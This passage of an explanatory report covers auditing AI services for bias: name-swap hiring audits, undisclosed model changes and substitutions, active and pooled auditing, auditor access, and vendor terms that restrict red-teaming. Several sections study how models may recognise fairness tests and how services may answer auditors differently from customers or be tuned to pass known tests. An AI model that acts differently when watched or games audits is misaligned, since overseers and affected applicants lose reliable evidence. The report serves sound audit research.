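Two results came fairly close to statistical significance after correction for the 36 tests. In hiring, applicants with Black-coded names were rated 0.047 points higher than those with White-coded names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), equivalent to an extra point for one Black-coded applicant in 21. In lending, the difference was 0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074). In a single test, a lending result that strong would occur by chance only about once in 400 times, but the correction requires the strongest of the 36 results to have a probability of roughly one in 720 or less.

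### Would the test have found a gap?

A test that finds no disparity may be too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by adding gaps of known size to the triage rankings and seeing whether their analysis recovered them. They measured the gaps in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the rankings normally vary.

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
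| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger gaps but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The disputed effects are about the size of those smaller gaps.

An equivalence test gives a more useful answer. The researchers first choose a margin, then ask whether the data rule out any gap larger than that. For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran used 0.067 positions, the largest ranking penalty in the charity benchmark. Their first hiring sample was too small to rule that out, so they collected 12,000 more ranked applications. In the combined data, the difference between Black-coded and White-coded names was 0.008 positions, with a standard error of 0.027. The far end of the 90% interval, which this test uses, is:

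0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052

This is below 0.067, so the hiring rankings rule out a penalty as large as the one in the charity study. The test is somewhat weaker than a fully planned one because the researchers decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result, which they disclosed. For hiring ratings, the bound was 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090.

The ranking tests for lending and triage rule out much less. They could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a penalty of 0.067 could exist in either domain. A small rating advantage for Black-coded names is also possible, and I would call it likely in lending if the result came from a single planned test. The margins came from another study's findings, so a gap within them isn't necessarily harmless. If an employer interviews only people rated 4 or higher, even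 a small average difference could keep someone from getting an interview.

### List position and a mistake in the wording test

Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions in the rankings, regardless of who they were. This effect was about twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings (0.094 against 0.049 standard deviations), but the interval for the difference between the two includes zero. The title *The Audit Decides the Verdict* therefore overstates the evidence, which shows that list position mattered about as much as any demographic effect and perhaps more.

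If an auditor always listed the White-coded name first, the effect of list position would look like racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by placing each group equally often in each list position and at each level of applicant quality.

They were less careful at first when they tested whether rewording the instructions changed the results. One version seemed to lower the ratings of Black-coded applicants by 0.32 points, but they had scheduled the Black-coded names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. When they compared the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

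### Do the models recognise the test?

When four résumés differ only in the name, the purpose of the test is rather obvious, and a model that recognized it might behave more carefully than it would in real hiring. To check whether the models could recognize the test, Vohra and Ravikiran showed them the earlier requests in a new session and asked what the requests had been for.

| Type of request | "Fairness test", multiple choice | "Fairness test", own words |
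|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from different races | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Applications of varying quality, names from different races | 70% | 2% |
| Applications of varying quality, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice question greatly exaggerates how often the models recognized a fairness test. They chose "fairness test" for 74% of the requests that contained no racial comparison, probably because the option suggested the answer. When the models had to describe the purpose of a request in their own words, they identified the obvious tests but almost none of the disguised ones. Neither question shows what happened inside a model while it was ranking the applicants, or whether recognizing a test changed the ranking.

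The models ranked the applicants equally in every obvious set. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden racial preference. A tie is also the correct answer for otherwise identical applications. Such a test doesn't show how a model would choose between real applicants, who are never identical, so auditors need sets in which the applicants' quality varies too.

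Gao and colleagues showed the models one applicant at a time. In the other audit, no model identified an application shown alone as a fairness test when asked to answer in its own words. Models recognizing the test therefore does not obviously explain the gaps that Gao and colleagues found, although some of the applicant names they used come from a famous study that was probably in the models' training data.

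### Why the two audits need not conflict

One audit found significant gaps in 10 of 14 models, while the other found none in 36 comparisons. Qwen3.5-397B, the only model in both audits, favoured Black-coded names by 1.04 points in the first. In the second, its hiring ratings also favoured them, but only slightly, and the uncertainty interval reached zero.

The studies also differed in the number and variety of applications. Gao and colleagues tested each model on 24,024 pairs with many different work histories. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 basic applications for hiring. In their yes-or-no test, the five models together made 600 decisions about Black-coded names and 600 about White-coded names. The gap was 0.2 percentage points, or about one decision. The 12 applications were apparently such clear cases that the name almost never mattered. A name is most likely to change the decision when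 the applicant is borderline, and a larger, more varied set will contain more borderline applicants.

The prompts also differed. Gao and colleagues gave the models each employer's name and the job's title, location and posting date, but no list of requirements, which may make irrelevant details more likely to affect the models' answers. The first audit reported results for each model separately, while the second mainly reported averages over five models, with a correction for 36 comparisons.

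Gao and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120b answered "yes" to 13% of applicants in their race test and to 45% in their gender test. They don't explain this difference, which is more than ten times as large as any racial gap they found.

The results suggest that recent models given a bare prompt show either no racial gap or a small preference for Black-coded names, which is still unequal treatment. They don't support the idea that every language model copies the preferences of human employers.

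### A screener that can't judge applicants

A screener that accepts everyone has an impact ratio of exactly 1, and one that tosses a fair coin has a ratio close to 1 over many applicants. An auditor therefore needs to know that the screener can tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones before giving much weight to a fairness result.

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested the free versions of eight chatbots by changing only the names on three résumés, each for a different job. On two of the résumés, the fast version of Grok gave the same average score with every group of names as with no name. It might have ranked as the fairest chatbot in a bias audit.

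Webster then submitted résumés for the wrong jobs. For a human resources manager job, Grok gave 92 out of 100 to the human resources candidate, 92 to a call centre manager and 89 to a finance manager. ChatGPT's fast version gave them 83, 61 and 24. In another test, Webster filled the résumé of a service worker who had no finance experience with absurd uses of finance terms, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave this applicant 92 for a finance director job, compared with 15 for a similar applicant without the finance terms.

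The score of 15 shows that Grok could reject someone. It seems to have reacted to keywords more than to relevant experience. Grok's repeated scores for the same résumé hardly varied, though Webster calls them unstable because they did badly on a standard measure of reliability. That measure is also low when a screener gives nearly every résumé the same score, which better describes the problem.

This was a small study with three main résumés, and a finance manager is at least partly suited to managing people. Still, the check is simple enough for any hiring audit to include. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the models' "yes" answers went to better applicants, which is a particular concern for GPT-3.5-turbo, which accepted 91% of applicants.

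### Cues other than names

Real résumés can indicate an applicant's gender and race through more than the name. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They changed the name, title, pronouns, memberships and some of the descriptive wording. For example, a woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". They kept work history, education and skills the same.

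Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role. Across the different instructions, the expert role significantly narrowed the gap in only seven of 15 cases and widened it in two.

To find the source of the gap, the researchers tested four of the models on 300 résumés, swapping the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptive wording. With the wording held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns significantly raised the salary in four of eight combinations of model and role. The "male" wording raised it in all eight. A paired-name audit would therefore have missed much of the difference.

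Some of this difference may not be bias. An employer could reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, whoever holds the job. A language model wrote the gendered phrases, and nobody checked whether human readers find them typical of men or women. But if real men and women describe themselves in these ways, a model that favors the men's wording will still disadvantage women. The race results are harder to interpret. When prompted to identify an applicant's group from the full profile, the models identified the White versions as White only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell.

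Whether a screener appears to favor men or women can also depend on the outcome the auditor measures, because it can invite more women to interview and still suggest paying them less. GPT-4o-mini accepted women 1.85 points more often than men in the audit by Gao and colleagues. In the audit by Keita and colleagues, the same model, acting as an ordinary recruiter, estimated salaries $899 higher for the male versions. In the smaller experiment, the wording accounted for that model's salary gap, while the name, title and pronouns had no significant effect.

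### What a bare prompt leaves out

An employer's hiring tool built on one of these models also has instructions, a job description, scoring rules and a cut-off. It may hide names or let the model reason before it answers. Each of these choices can change the result. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the hiring advantage for Black-coded names fell from 0.075 rating points to 0.009. In Webster's test, the fast version of Gemini scored the weakest résumé 8 to 24 points lower with a name on it than with the words "Name Redacted", whichever group the name belonged to.

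In the pain study by Young and Matthews, the choice of model and settings affected responses far more than the patient's identity did. Across 24 configurations, the share of responses that gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patients was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An auditor who tests one configuration therefore learns little about another, even if both use the same model.

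Tests that use a bare prompt most closely resemble a manager pasting a résumé into a chatbot. They provide much weaker evidence about a tool that a company has configured, and they don't show whom the company finally hires. Employers could run paired-name tests on the tools they have configured, using their own job descriptions and cut-offs, or let outsiders do so.

Outsiders can also apply for the jobs, as Kline and colleagues did. This tests the whole process from the application form to the telephone call, including any software and the recruiter who reads its output. They found that racial gaps varied little with the outside company that ran an employer's hiring website, so screening software probably did not explain why some employers discriminated more than others. They sent their applications between 2019 and 2021, before employers could have used the language models tested in these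 audits. A similar experiment today could show whether applicants are treated unequally, but outsiders would need the employer's records to tell whether the model or the recruiter was responsible.

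## Services that change or answer auditors differently

The hiring audits, like all black-box audits, tested particular models on particular dates. Anyone who applies the results to another customer must assume that the customer gets the same system, both on the day of the audit and afterwards. That assumption fails if the vendor updates the service, if a company runs a different model from the one it advertises, or if the auditor gets different answers from everyone else.

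### The same recordings in 2020, 2021 and 2022

In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) collected about 1.76 million answers from commercial APIs, including those of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. They sent the same test data to the APIs in different years and compared the answers. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of API and dataset.

One dataset had 2,000 short recordings of people saying a digit with an American, French or German accent. The services recognised the digit this often:

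| Service | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 74.7% | 78.0% | 74.1% |
| Google | 30.1% | 54.3% | 52.8% |
| Microsoft | 82.7% | 81.1% | 78.3% |

Overall accuracy hides much of the change. Between 2020 and 2021, IBM's service gained 66 correct answers, but 20.6% of its answers, or 412, were different. If x answers went from wrong to right and y from right to wrong, then:

x − y = 66 and x + y ≤ 412, so y ≤ 173

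The service may therefore have misrecognised up to 173 recordings in 2021 that it had recognised correctly in 2020. The true number is probably lower, because some answers will have changed from one wrong digit to another.

Higher accuracy did not always narrow the gap between groups. Google's service improved on the digits, but its accuracy gap between accents widened. Microsoft's image labelling also became more accurate while its gender gap grew. An old finding about subgroups may therefore still hold after a vendor announces a better model.

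Confidence scores changed too. The average confidence of Microsoft's service on the digits rose by about 32% from 2020 to 2021, although its accuracy fell slightly. A customer who kept using a confidence threshold from an earlier audit would have accepted more answers from a less accurate service.

A yearly test can also miss a change. On another set of recordings, IBM's accuracy was 98.3% in 2020, 91.2% in 2021 and 98.5% in 2022. Someone who tested only in 2020 and 2022 would have missed the drop.

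### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's API offered both versions, labelled by date, so the study did not uncover a secret change.

| Test of GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
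| Code that passed the tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removal of other text | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |

Many readers took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of that version, objected that the study had measured behaviour, which vendors adjust often and easily, rather than capability. For example, the June model put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers counted the result as a failure because it would not run as returned. The revised paper added the third row of the table, which supports the objection by showing that the June model wrote better code once the extra text was removed.

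The objection about prime numbers is more complicated. The first version of the paper had used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. The critique tested composite numbers as well and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always "composite". The revised paper used 500 numbers of each kind. The June model got 499 of the composites right but only 12 of the primes:

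(499 + 12) / 1,000 = 51.1%

That is what guessing "composite" almost every time would produce. But always guessing "prime" would give 50%, so it can't explain the March model's 84%. The two tests probably gave different results because they used different composites. The critique left out any composite with a prime factor below 30, while the revised paper drew composites at random, and about 95% of those in its range have such a factor. The March model could apparently recognise even numbers and multiples of five as composite, and guessed on harder numbers.

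A change in a service's answer format or in how often it refuses to answer can break customers' software and mislead auditors. If a hiring audit counts only a bare "yes" as acceptance, a new version that writes "Yes, because..." will seem to reject everyone. Auditors should save the complete answers so they can score them both strictly and leniently, and they should count refusals separately for each subgroup.

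Repeating identical prompts, as Young and Matthews recommend for name tests, also helps auditors separate changes between versions from random variation. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion survey questions differed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs, so most of the 27% was a real difference between the versions.

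### Hourly and daily monitoring

Newer studies check services far more often. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a single letter, "x", to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider.

Some APIs return the logarithms of a language model's highest probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). These values vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process requests in batches of different sizes. The researchers therefore compared averages over 24 hourly answers with averages over the previous 24. They reported a change only when the difference was both large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the usual difference for that endpoint.

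Only three of the 37 suspected changes were in closed models. The other 34 were in open models, although providers might be expected to leave a published model alone. The three were on endpoints run by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which were observed for a combined 11.3 years, compared with 31.5 years for the other providers' endpoints.

No provider confirmed the changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs.

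Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoided this requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by using only the text of the answers. They looked for prompts to which a model's answers begin with different tokens even at the lowest temperature. On such a prompt, the most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied, so even a small change to the model is likely to alter how often each one appears. They collected 50 answers to each of five prompts as a reference, then three new answers to each prompt every day.

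Three answers are very few. If a prompt normally produces two tokens equally often, all three answers will agree by chance a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the chance that this happens for all of them on one day is:

(1/4)⁵ ≈ 1 in 1,000

The researchers also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. In 23 days they found such changes at eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. This is good evidence that the method finds real changes, though the other seven have no such confirmation.

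Neither method measures whether an error gap has changed, and a new server might alter a few probabilities without affecting any group. Both are useful to an auditor because they are cheap. Hourly monitoring with the text-only method would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, so an auditor could leave it running and repeat the expensive subgroup test only after an alarm. Face or speech services would need a different check, such as sending the same small set of photographs or recordings every week.

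### Is it the advertised model?

Because anyone can download an open model such as Meta's Llama, many companies sell access to the same model. A company can cut its costs by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or by running a cheaper model under the same name. An auditor who reports an error gap for "Llama" may therefore have tested a quantized version or a different model.

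*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether an API's answers come from the same distribution as those of a reference copy of the model. The auditor sends the same prompts to both, with the same settings, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each.

The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates:

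average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the API's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

Suppose two answers have 12 matching tokens on average when both come from the first set, 14 when both come from the second, and 11 when one comes from each. The result is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. If the same model produced both sets, answers would be about as similar between the sets as within them, and the result would be close to zero. To check whether 4 could be due to chance, a program repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two new sets and recalculates the result. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 4 or more, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

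In simulations with 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, detecting a real difference about three times in four. The differences included quantization and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-made). The researchers then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 failed. At a false alarm rate of 1%, chance alone would produce fewer than one failure on average. Each test cost less than a dollar.

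All of Perplexity's endpoints failed the test. The answers from its version of one Llama model differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo's did. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model, because its answers were less varied than the reference answers, and a different temperature setting could cause that even with the correct weights. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, a co-author, is also a founder of Together AI, and states that the researchers did not share the work with any of the providers before publication.

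A service that fails the test is not necessarily less accurate. On a programming task, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. A customer of an endpoint that fails should not rely on an audit of the original model, but only a new audit can show whether the error gap between subgroups is larger or smaller.

### What substitution tests miss

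The test often misses small differences. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that it detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. Asking models to identify themselves did not help either. Their answers often identified their family and developer but did not reliably indicate their size or whether they were quantized.

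Honest providers cause false alarms when they use different temperatures, add their own hidden instructions or discourage the model from repeating itself, often without documenting these choices. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated the older tests to prevent these false alarms. The adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and another test then never detected a substitute model that answered 10% of 200 requests.

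*DiFR* (2025) describes the rank-based uniformity test, which takes one answer per prompt from the API and about 100 from a local copy of the model. The test ranks the API's answer among the local answers by how probable each is under the local model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts.

API-TAIL's own method separates a shift in all the answers from a few odd ones. It first calculates how surprising each answer is for the advertised model:

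z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A provider's settings tend to shift all the z scores together, so the method finds the temperature that centers them on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares this count with the highest that honest settings would normally produce.

The researchers mixed real answers from substitute models with answers from the advertised model. With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged endpoints that served only the advertised model at most 6.9% of the time. These results are much better than those of the older tests, but in one setting the method never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests.

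All these comparisons need a trustworthy copy of the model. Outsiders have no such copy of Amazon's face matching service or of closed language models. An auditor can compare such a service only with its earlier answers or with another company's version of it, and neither comparison shows which version is right.

Auditors who buy access directly from the vendor avoid the risk that a reseller has substituted a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found that substitution was widespread among those it tested. It recommends running a benchmark in at least three separate sessions and rejecting the endpoint if the standard deviation of its accuracy exceeds 5%. Three sessions give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation. If results are normally distributed and the measured value is 5 points,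 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 31 points.

### Choosing the next query

An auditor who has to repeat a test every time the service changes will want to use fewer queries. Auditors usually decide beforehand what to send, such as a random sample from each group. Active auditing instead uses the answers received so far to choose the next input.

Suppose two candidate models fit every answer the service has given, but one has a gap of 2 points between groups and the other a gap of 12. They give the same scores to 900 of the 1,000 texts the auditor has not yet sent and different scores to the other 100. Only those 100 can help the auditor choose between the candidates, so the next queries should come from them.

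In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Yan and Zhang applied this idea to the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues write in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) that the method offers strong guarantees but depends on candidates that closely imitate the service, which is impractical for a large language model.

Hartmann's team therefore needed the candidate models only to help choose queries. They trained two small language models to fit the answers received so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two gaps. The auditor queries the texts on which the models disagree most, retrains the models with the new answers, and stops when the interval between the two gaps is narrow enough, taking its midpoint as the estimate.

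The gap in this study is a difference in ranking quality, measured by how often the service scores a text that should score high (such as a hateful comment) above one that shouldn't. The table shows the average number of queries needed to estimate the gap to within a given error.

| Service | Error allowed | Active auditing | Random sample from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately biased hate speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
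| Deliberately biased hate speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging professions from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging professions from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest reduction in queries, a factor of 41, was for a detector that the researchers had trained on falsified labels to create a gap of 0.14. For the commercial model, the reduction was about fivefold, and the number of queries for random sampling was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 564 to 3,060. The last row means little because GPT-4.1-mini's true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who guessed zero without sending any queries would have been within 0.05 of it.

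The researchers could count the queries needed because they knew the true gap. A real auditor doesn't know it and has to trust the interval between the two candidates. If neither candidate behaves much like the service, the true gap may lie outside that interval. Active auditing also assumes that the service stays the same throughout the test, because answers from an earlier version would misdirect the search. Checking the final estimate against a modest random sample is a sensible precaution.

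### Comparing the audit with users' records

Customers of the same AI service can get different systems on the same day by accident. In August 2025 an error at Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A later change increased the share, which peaked at 16%. Some users got worse answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted each other, and an auditor could have been in either group.

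A vendor could also deliberately make its service treat auditors differently, and a language model may recognise a test without the vendor's involvement. To check for either, an auditor can ask customers to share their inputs and the outputs they received, then send the same inputs from the audit account and compare the outputs.

An auditor who compares a service's answers with records of the answers customers received needs to run the same inputs twice, because answers can vary between runs. Suppose the auditor's two runs disagree on 20 of 400 inputs, but the first run disagrees with the customers' records on 40. If the service treated auditors and customers alike, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. The auditor should then check whether the customers' answers were worse, and for which groups.

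Comparing an audit's answers with customers' records can show that the audit doesn't describe what customers received, but not why. The vendor may have updated the service between the audit and the customer's query, or the customer may have used different settings. Comparing answers from the same day rules out an update between dates, and recording the settings helps identify differences in them. The records also have to come from someone who can see the full query. A rejected job applicant knows what was in the résumé but not what instructions the employer's software sent with it.

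A small set of records can easily miss a rare difference. If 0.8% of requests receive different treatment at random, the chance that 300 records include none of them is:

0.992³⁰⁰ ≈ 9%

Even if 300 customer records all matched the answers auditors received, the auditors could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of customer records differ. And customers who agree to share their records may not be the ones who get different answers.

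### Pooling several auditors' counts

One auditor may not have enough suitable inputs. Hospitals have patient records and employers have job applications, but they can't freely share them. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that each organisation send its own queries and share only four counts: the number of queries about each of two groups, and the number of positive decisions each group received.

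Adding up the counts can give a very different result from averaging the auditors' gaps, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor | 45 of 90 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | −10 points |
| Second auditor | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | −10 points |
| Both together | 46 of 100 (46%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | +22 points |

Each auditor finds that the service favours group B, but their combined results favour group A, because most of group A's queries went through the auditor who recorded higher rates of positive decisions. This is Simpson's paradox. Biswas and colleagues use the combined results, which is correct for measuring how often each group gets a positive decision overall, provided the combined queries resemble those of the service's users. The gaps between groups that each auditor finds separately better show whether the service treats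 similar cases differently, so auditors should publish both.

Auditors who pool their results have to trust each other, because they can't check another organisation's counts without seeing its queries. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones could make an unfair model appear fair by reporting invented counts. The proposed defence divides the audit into rounds with a fixed number of queries. Each auditor compares the others' new reports with their own earlier ones and gives less weight to anyone whose figures are inconsistent. On average, this reduced the error by up to 78%. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, a moderately or very unfair model never passed as fair. Verdicts on models close to the line between fair and unfair were harder to protect, because a small error can change them.

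The defence deals with dishonest auditors, not a dishonest service. Biswas and colleagues assume that the platform can't distinguish audit queries from ordinary ones and so answers both alike. Auditors could test part of that assumption by sending the same harmless inputs from their separate accounts. If one account gets consistently different answers, something is wrong, but even if all the answers match, customers may still be getting different ones.

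### What cannot be detected

Auditors can't find out whether a service answers them differently from its customers just by sending it more queries. If one service is fair to everyone, and another gives auditors the same fair answers but gives its customers unfair ones, the two would produce the same audit data. No statistical method could tell them apart from those data alone. Auditors need evidence from outside the audit, such as customers' records, or wider access to the system.

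Chauvin and colleagues proved in 2026 that, as the temperature approaches zero, a very small change to a model becomes practically undetectable from the first output token if one token is clearly the most likely. The same change becomes easy to detect if two tokens are exactly tied for most likely. An auditor who sees no change on ordinary prompts has therefore learned little about whether the model has changed slightly.

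Even with a perfect tie, some uncertainty remains. Suppose the original model chooses equally between two tokens and the changed model always gives one of them. With n answers from each, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of missing the change is at least:

1 / 2ⁿ⁺¹

The risk is about 6% with three answers and 0.05% with ten, and no number of answers removes it entirely. The result also applies only to the moment of the test, since the vendor can change the service afterward.

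## How much access auditors need and what the law allows

Vendors rarely have to give outside auditors customer records or access to the system's internals. Even an outsider who only sends test queries may be violating the vendor's terms.

### The argument for more than queries

Casper and colleagues describe several limits of auditing an AI system through queries alone. The system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors choose the ones they expect to matter and may overlook other failures. Queries also can't show which part of a service produced a response. A chatbot's refusal, for example, may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. A service can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers without fixing the flaw. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs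 often misidentify the cause of a failure and give the developer little help with repairs beyond more training on the failed examples.

Weights help mainly because they let an auditor calculate gradients, which show how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Suppose an auditor wants to find the smallest change to a photograph that makes a service miss a true match. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers (200 × 200 × 3). With only black-box access, the auditor could estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time, which takes about 120,000 queries. With the weights, the auditor can calculate all 120,000 values in one backward pass through the network.

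An auditor with the weights can also train the model further to see whether harmful abilities return, or study its internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If a second program could not predict from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence of equal treatment than sample answers. An auditor could run the same check for race on a résumé screener. Finding no trace of race would be reassuring, but a model can encode an applicant's race without using it, so a trace would prove little.

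Documents and data can give auditors information that the weights don't contain, such as who labelled the training data, which groups that data left out, what the developer's own tests found and how the developer responded. Auditors can then test what the developer didn't. Deployment details help them judge how the service affects the public.

Most of this argument concerns rare and severe failures, such as a prompt that makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions. If one photograph in 10,000 triggers a failure, 1,000 random queries have less than a 10% chance of finding one, so a directed search is far better. But an error gap is a difference between two averages, and a random sample is the right way to measure an average. The paper also reaches milder conclusions than its title suggests, namely that auditors should disclose what access they had and that more access allows much more scrutiny.

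### O'Neil's reply

Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithmic auditing company, answered each of the five complaints in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She accepts that black-box tests can't separate a system's components and offer little help with repairs, but she doesn't regard these as flaws. She thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and engineers should find out what, because someone paid to do both jobs would have a reason to find problems that are easy to fix. She also considers most explanations of algorithms nonsense, and she doesn't mind how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a varied set of discrimination tests.

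She responds to the complaint about untested inputs by using historical data instead of inventing inputs. She gets all the data she can, from the companies or through regulators, and examines how the system treated actual people.

Those records are a form of outside-the-box access, as Casper and colleagues define it. O'Neil therefore makes a good case that auditors can study outcomes without seeing the weights, but not that queries from an ordinary account are enough. The researchers who tested Amazon's gender classifier or Google's speech recognition had no customer records.

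Cen and Alur take a position between the two. They argue that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under test, but they leave open when an auditor needs more. A service may respond differently to auditors than to customers, so their claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong.

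### One question with three kinds of access

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a face-matching service rejects darker-skinned women more often than lighter-skinned men. The auditor sends 500 pairs of photographs from each group, each pair showing the same person. The service misses 60 matches for the women (12%) and 20 for the men (4%). The gap is 8 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 11. Access to the weights would not make this estimate any more precise. Other questions about the same gap need other evidence:

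| Question | Queries | Weights | Documents and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the gap on the chosen photographs? | Measure it directly | Add little | Add little |
| What causes it? | Give clues, if the auditor changes one feature at a time | Show what the model responds to | Show which groups the training data left out |
| What about untested photographs? | Give an estimate for similar ones | Find failures faster, but not how common they are | Suggest where to look |
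| What about another customer's threshold? | Give an answer if the service returns scores | Give the same answer | Reveal which threshold the customer uses |
| What happens to real users? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can tell, if they include the right answers |

The condition in the last row is a serious restriction. If 60 of every 1,000 logins fail in one group and 30 in another, the first group may have more false rejections or more impostors, and an auditor can't tell which from the bank's log. O'Neil's method works best when the audit is about the outcome itself, such as the share of applicants a screener accepts. It also requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

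Casper and colleagues are right that the cause of a failure matters, even if finding it isn't the auditor's job, because someone has to decide whether the vendor should retrain the model or the customer should buy a better camera. Queries alone may not reveal the cause. In the dispute over skin colour and short hair in Gender Shades, for example, nobody outside the companies could count the short-haired women in the training data.

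### What vendors' terms forbid

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the rules of seven developers of generative AI, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. It found that the terms of service for popular systems prohibited much of the research on safety flaws, such as attempts to bypass safeguards or produce hate speech. A company could close the account of a researcher who broke these terms, or sue. Sending an automated résumé screener identical résumés with different names would not normally break such rules, but testing whether a chatbot can be made to insult some groups more than others might.

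Longpre's team knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. Midjourney suspended researchers' accounts most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could imitate existing works. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Only three of the seven companies the team examined had an appeals process that it could find.

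Publishing findings is also risky. Without clear rules on what they may release, some researchers delay their findings or share them only with close contacts, and others choose safer topics. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's many contributors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common such caution is. It also omits anyone the risk had already deterred.

Losing the account may matter more to an auditor of subgroup failures than the small chance of a lawsuit. A suspension halfway through a test leaves some groups with fewer results than others and prevents the auditor from retesting the service after an update.

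### Sandvig v. Barr

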